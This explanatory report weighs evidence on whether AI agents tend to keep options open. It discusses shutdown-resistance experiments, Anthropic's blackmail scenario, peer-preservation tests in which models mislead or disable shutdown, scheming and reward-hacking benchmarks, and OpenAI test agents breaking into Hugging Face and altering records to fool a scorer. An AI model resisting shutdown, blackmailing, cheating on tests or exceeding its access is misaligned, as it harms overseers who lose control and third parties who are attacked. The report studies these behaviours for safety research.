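In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model, Anthropic said that when two copies talked with almost no instructions, they turned to questions of consciousness in 90–100% of conversations. Later they usually moved on to profuse gratitude, spiritual language, emoji and silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to produce it. The model also reached this state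 within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which gave it harmful tasks.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation, which is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would grow 17-fold in 30 turns, even if neither copy wanted that outcome.

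The endpoint also depended on the rules of the experiment. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual stage. This is evidence that bliss was not a goal of the models, since an agent pursuing it would have kept talking.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran conversations of 60 messages and found the same attractor in four of seven models, from four developers. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, performativity for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. A prediction based on one version of Claude may therefore fail for the next.

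Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. Conversations between copies of the same model began in a shared region and ended in a region typical of that model. When they paired different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the models' usual endpoints. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only 27% of the way. A model's endpoint with its own copies therefore isn't enough to predict its endpoint with other models.

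These endpoints can still matter for safety. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful requests after the conversations and found that the share of safe responses rose, especially after conversations that had reached the bliss attractor. They don't attribute this to the attractor, because the conversations that reached it came mostly from different models than those that didn't. For one model, a conversation about arithmetic also raised the share of safe responses.

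### Does competition select for power-seeking?

A broader equilibrium argument starts from competition among companies, or among AI agents themselves, for customers, money and computing power. Agents that acquire more of these do better, and people make more agents like them. The conclusion is that the agents that remain will be those that seek power, whatever developers intend.

If the equilibrium is thermodynamic, the conclusion doesn't follow, because competition alone doesn't determine the outcome. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares models in which agents exchange money. One satisfies detailed balance and ends in a Boltzmann distribution, while another violates it and has a steady state with circulation, so the final distribution depends on the rules of exchange. Anyone making a thermodynamic argument about AI would have to specify those rules, and the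 rules would have to stay fixed long enough for the system to approach equilibrium. Suppose a market closes half the distance to its equilibrium every 12 months. If new AI models or laws move the equilibrium every 4 months, the market covers only about 21% of the distance before the equilibrium moves again.

Game theorists use the word "equilibrium" differently from physicists. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two developers each choose between cautious agents and agents that grab resources aggressively. If both choose cautious agents, each earns 3, and if both choose aggressive agents, each earns 2. If only one chooses aggressive agents, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns more by choosing aggressive agents, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 although they could have had 3.

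This is a real danger, but it depends on the payoffs. If a regulator fines each aggressive developer 2, caution becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Caution can also be an equilibrium without a fine if the developers meet repeatedly and each would respond to aggression by being aggressive from then on. With these payoffs, that works if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Mutual aggression is still an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which one will occur.

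An evolutionary equilibrium is a mix of traits that selection no longer changes. Traits must pass from one generation to the next and affect how many copies there are, but nobody has to choose well. A forum commenter with the username "random developer" thinks language models only partly meet these conditions. New models build on what worked in earlier ones, but only as fast as companies design and release them, which is slow. The commenter expects selection to speed up if models keep learning after deployment or get better at passing information between runs, as agents did on secret message boards before the Hugging Face break-in.

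The speed of selection matters. If 1% of agents seek power and this raises their ratio to other agents by 10% per generation, they need about 48 generations to reach half the population. With a new generation every four months, that takes 16 years. If safety testing removes half of the power-seeking agents in each generation, the ratio falls by 45% per generation instead. Developers can also copy a rival's useful abilities without copying its goals, which animals can't do.

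Evolution doesn't always favor the most aggressive strategy either. In a standard model of animal conflict, hawks fight over food, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. If winning the food adds 2 to an animal's fitness and losing a fight subtracts 4, the stable population is half hawks and half doves, because hawks would injure each other too often if they were more common. Tarsney similarly expects power-seeking to be less attractive where many parties hold each other in check.

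A defender can reply that selection can be dangerous without reaching equilibrium. If customers prefer agents that get things done by any available means, each round of retraining and replacement may push agents further in that direction. That is plausible, but it is a testable claim about what buyers and developers reward. One way to test it is to measure how often successive models take access they don't need for a task, and check whether the models that do this more often gain users.

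Arguments about some endpoints also don't need to assume equilibrium, because nobody can leave those endpoints once they are reached. If AI systems had a 2% chance each year of taking power permanently, the chance that they would have done so within 50 years would be 64%, whatever else happened in the meantime. That figure assumes the yearly risk doesn't fall. If it halved every year, the total would never reach 4%. There may also be a safe endpoint, such as reliable methods for controlling AI that people never lose. If the yearly chance of reaching it were 6% and the chance of a takeover 2%, a takeover would come first about a quarter of the time. Estimating those two rates requires studying what developers and governments do before either endpoint is reached.

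## What trained agents have been observed to do

Several of the arguments so far imply that capable agents will keep their options open, which includes avoiding shutdown and gaining access and resources. If this is a general tendency, it should appear in most capable models, however developers trained them, and on most tasks. If it comes from particular kinds of training, its frequency should vary widely between models and depend on the training data, the rewards and the wording of the instructions.

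Many observations fit both accounts. A model that avoids shutdown while working on a task might have a general tendency to survive, or it might just be trying to finish the task, which its training rewarded. Experiments are more informative if they change one thing, such as the instructions or the stage of training, and keep the rest the same.

The instrumental convergence thesis lies somewhere between the two accounts. Under that thesis, survival is useful to an agent that still has something to do, so we should expect it to resist shutdown more during a task than afterward. An agent driven by a causal entropic force or a goal of maximizing empowerment would resist shutdown in both cases, because being switched off would leave it with no options.

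### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave 13 models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

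When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) describe a similar test at Google DeepMind, with 1,000 episodes of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, without first trying to save its answers.

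| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 episodes each.

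The last row is hard to reconcile with a drive to keep options open for their own sake. The models had finished their work, so resisting could only have protected their own future, and none of them resisted. Gemini did not resist in any of 1,000 episodes, so its rate of resistance in that setting is probably below 0.3%. The models could still have a weak preference for survival that their readiness to follow instructions outweighs.

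The models may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 33% of the noncompliant episodes without advance instructions, Gemini questioned whether the message was part of the challenge. There were fewer noncompliant episodes when it was instructed to allow shutdown, but it questioned the message in 89% of them. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

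Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the model's resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. A commenter on their post objected that the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that a clear instruction had then outweighed this reasoning. A member of the team replied that the model had taken its goal from the prompt and that people can limit such a goal with further instructions, and was more worried about goals that a model carries from one context to another. The commenter answered that an agent would be about as dangerous if it rediscovered the value of survival in every new task.

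The experiments support the commenter's conditional claim, since an unfinished task made some models resist. They provide no evidence of a tendency that operates regardless of what the agent is doing. It is less clear how reassuring the 100% figures are, because Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Safety here therefore depended on fairly small differences in wording.

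### When nobody assigns the goal

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Pressure to finish a task doesn't fully explain such behavior. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by another commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, that most models still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails described a replacement with the same goals.

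Some of the models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others distrusted the description of the replacement, and some went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

This is better evidence for a general tendency than the math problems, because the models acted to avoid being replaced even though no assigned task required it. However, the emails included both the threat and a secret that could stop it, and a model that has learned from human stories may just be continuing the plot. Researchers could test this by offering an equally effective but dull way to delay the replacement, such as rescheduling a meeting.

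*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown, for example by giving misleading answers or disabling the shutdown process. Nobody had asked them to do this, and the prompts only described past interactions with the other model. In some cases the rates reached 99%. The models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

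This shows that models can act on goals that nobody assigned, even against the user's instructions. It is less clear that the goal is related to keeping options open. Defenders of the general tendency could argue that allies are useful, but an uncooperative peer is of little use as an ally. A habit of loyalty learned from human writing would explain why past cooperation matters, though that explanation also needs testing.

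Other experiments produced almost no such behavior. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Elstner describes four realistic settings in which agents had opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. The rate of scheming was close to zero, except in one setting where Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed in 3% of runs. Prompt passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rates a lot, but passages taken from the prompts of real products rarely did.

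*SchemeArena* (2026) compares agents under pressure, with an explicit long-term goal in the prompt, with both, and with neither. Adding the goal made the largest difference, and scheming rates rose to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested. This fits the idea that goals make instrumental behavior more likely, but the experimenters supplied the goal.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found a similar dependence on prompts that emphasize goals, and that businesses almost never use such language. Dawn Song, whose team ran the peer-preservation experiments, replied that their prompts didn't use such language either, so it can't explain every case.

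The choice of scenario also matters. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations from the summer of 2026 as a record of what happens when researchers actively look for serious misalignment. Rates from such simulations are evidence of what models can do under some conditions, not of how often they do it in ordinary use. There are also real incidents, such as when an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib to make him change his mind about rejecting its code. The attack was a coercive means to an end, but we can't infer from a single incident how common such behavior is.

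### How the rates change during training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages, through its post-training. Sixteen versions answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior and similar strategies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed such behavior.

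| Stage of training | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Preference training, which is related to learning from human feedback, uses pairs of better and worse answers. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to math problems.

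Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing flagged answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rise after preference training is less certain. There, 18 prompts started producing flagged answers and 8 stopped, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share of flagged answers fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

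The final model did not have a higher rate of instrumental behavior than the one before it, as it should have if reinforcement learning generally strengthened such behavior. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct math or code give a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. But their measure covers only what the models write, which may differ from what they would do, and some of the prompts encourage suspicious answers. One prompt is to organize a climate conference and include any steps that people might not immediately notice.

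The labels also depend on the judge. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 69% of them on average but only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak is doubtful. They agreed on 88% for the final model. Even if the fall is real, the model may still use such reasoning as often as before and only express it less.

A comparison of two related models suggests that reinforcement learning may increase cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching through logs and building data pipelines. The share of runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went directly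 to reinforcement learning. Because the two models differ in their whole post-training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman also found that simple changes to the test environment removed about 88% of the cheating without reducing the models' success at the tasks. Many models therefore cheated because they had an easy opportunity, and did the work honestly without one.

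Differences in which behaviors earn reward can explain the results of both studies. Passing a check through a shortcut may earn reward, so reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common. Writing about how to evade shutdown earns no reward on a math problem. A general tendency that all reinforcement learning strengthens would explain the cheating result, but not why OLMo gave fewer instrumental answers.

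### What the OpenAI agents were trying to do

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The most detailed account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

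The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, they found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the answers the agents already had would have been enough. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

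Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) gives the same main motive in a summary of the investigation. Other agents sought solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

Defenders of a general tendency can point out that the agents gathered access, credentials and allies, all typical examples of means that serve many ends, without anyone asking them to. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack soon joined in the attack, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

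Critics can reply that the agents sought access in order to pass a test, and this kind of training usually rewards passing tests. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behavior, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The agents on the message board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have found the board.

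Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the group could learn about the scorer. A strong drive for individual survival would have worked against this. The sacrifice was often small, because the agents that organized these experiments looked for volunteers that had little budget left or thought they could no longer pass. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents, which resembles the behavior in the peer-preservation experiments.

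At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, although the behavior looks like an attempt to escape human oversight. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents will seek access on a large scale when it helps them achieve something else, but much weaker evidence that they value access for its own sake. Hugging Face suffered the attack either way, so an agent can be dangerous without having power as a final goal.

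### Cheating and power-seeking

Cheating means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Seeking power means gaining abilities that could be used for other purposes later. An agent that invents its test results cheats but gains no new access, while one that collects passwords it doesn't need gains power even if it does its task honestly. The OpenAI agents did both, but most tests of cheating don't measure power seeking.

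The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much cheating varies. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes crossing a boundary and tampering with the scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

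| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and rates among Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight. If all capable agents tend to cheat, developers can evidently make that tendency much weaker. These differences in rates fit well with the view that cheating depends on how a model is trained, although the tracker doesn't show which aspects of training caused them.

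A low rate in one test also doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. Two OpenAI models have the lowest rates in the table, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months before it released these models. Many of those agents faced impossible tasks, while Gray Swan uses ordinary ones. Thaman similarly found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of these increases may be due to chance, since each model ran only once per task and prompt. The true rates may be higher than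 such studies report, because automated monitors miss some cases. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds for this reason.

### Does option-keeping grow with capability?

Defenders expect instrumental behavior to increase as agents improve, because better planners will notice more ways that survival and access are useful. The commenter who disputed the DeepMind team's interpretation thinks current models reason this way too rarely for it to be a fixed habit, and that more training on long tasks will change this.

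The evidence is mixed so far on whether larger or more capable models misbehave more often. In Palisade's original test, the three most capable models resisted shutdown most often. On InstrumentalEval, the final 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave flagged answers to 17 of the 76 prompts, compared with 9 for the smaller one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In *SchemeArena*, a long-term goal led to scheming in 81% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 79% with the larger Qwen3-32B. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models that Gray Swan tested, had the lowest rate of cheating.

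Most of these comparisons can't separate the effects of capability from those of training, since the models differ in both. More capable models may also follow instructions better, so a growing tendency to keep options open could stay hidden until the instructions are unclear or missing.

Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggests giving a model its goal through fine-tuning instead of a prompt, then testing whether it resists shutdown. Researchers could do this with several sizes of one model and several unrelated goals, and reward only some of the models during training for acquiring more access than their task needs. They would then offer each model extra access in a new situation. If larger models took it more often regardless of their goal and training, that would support a general tendency. If only the models rewarded for extra access took it, the training would be the better explanation.
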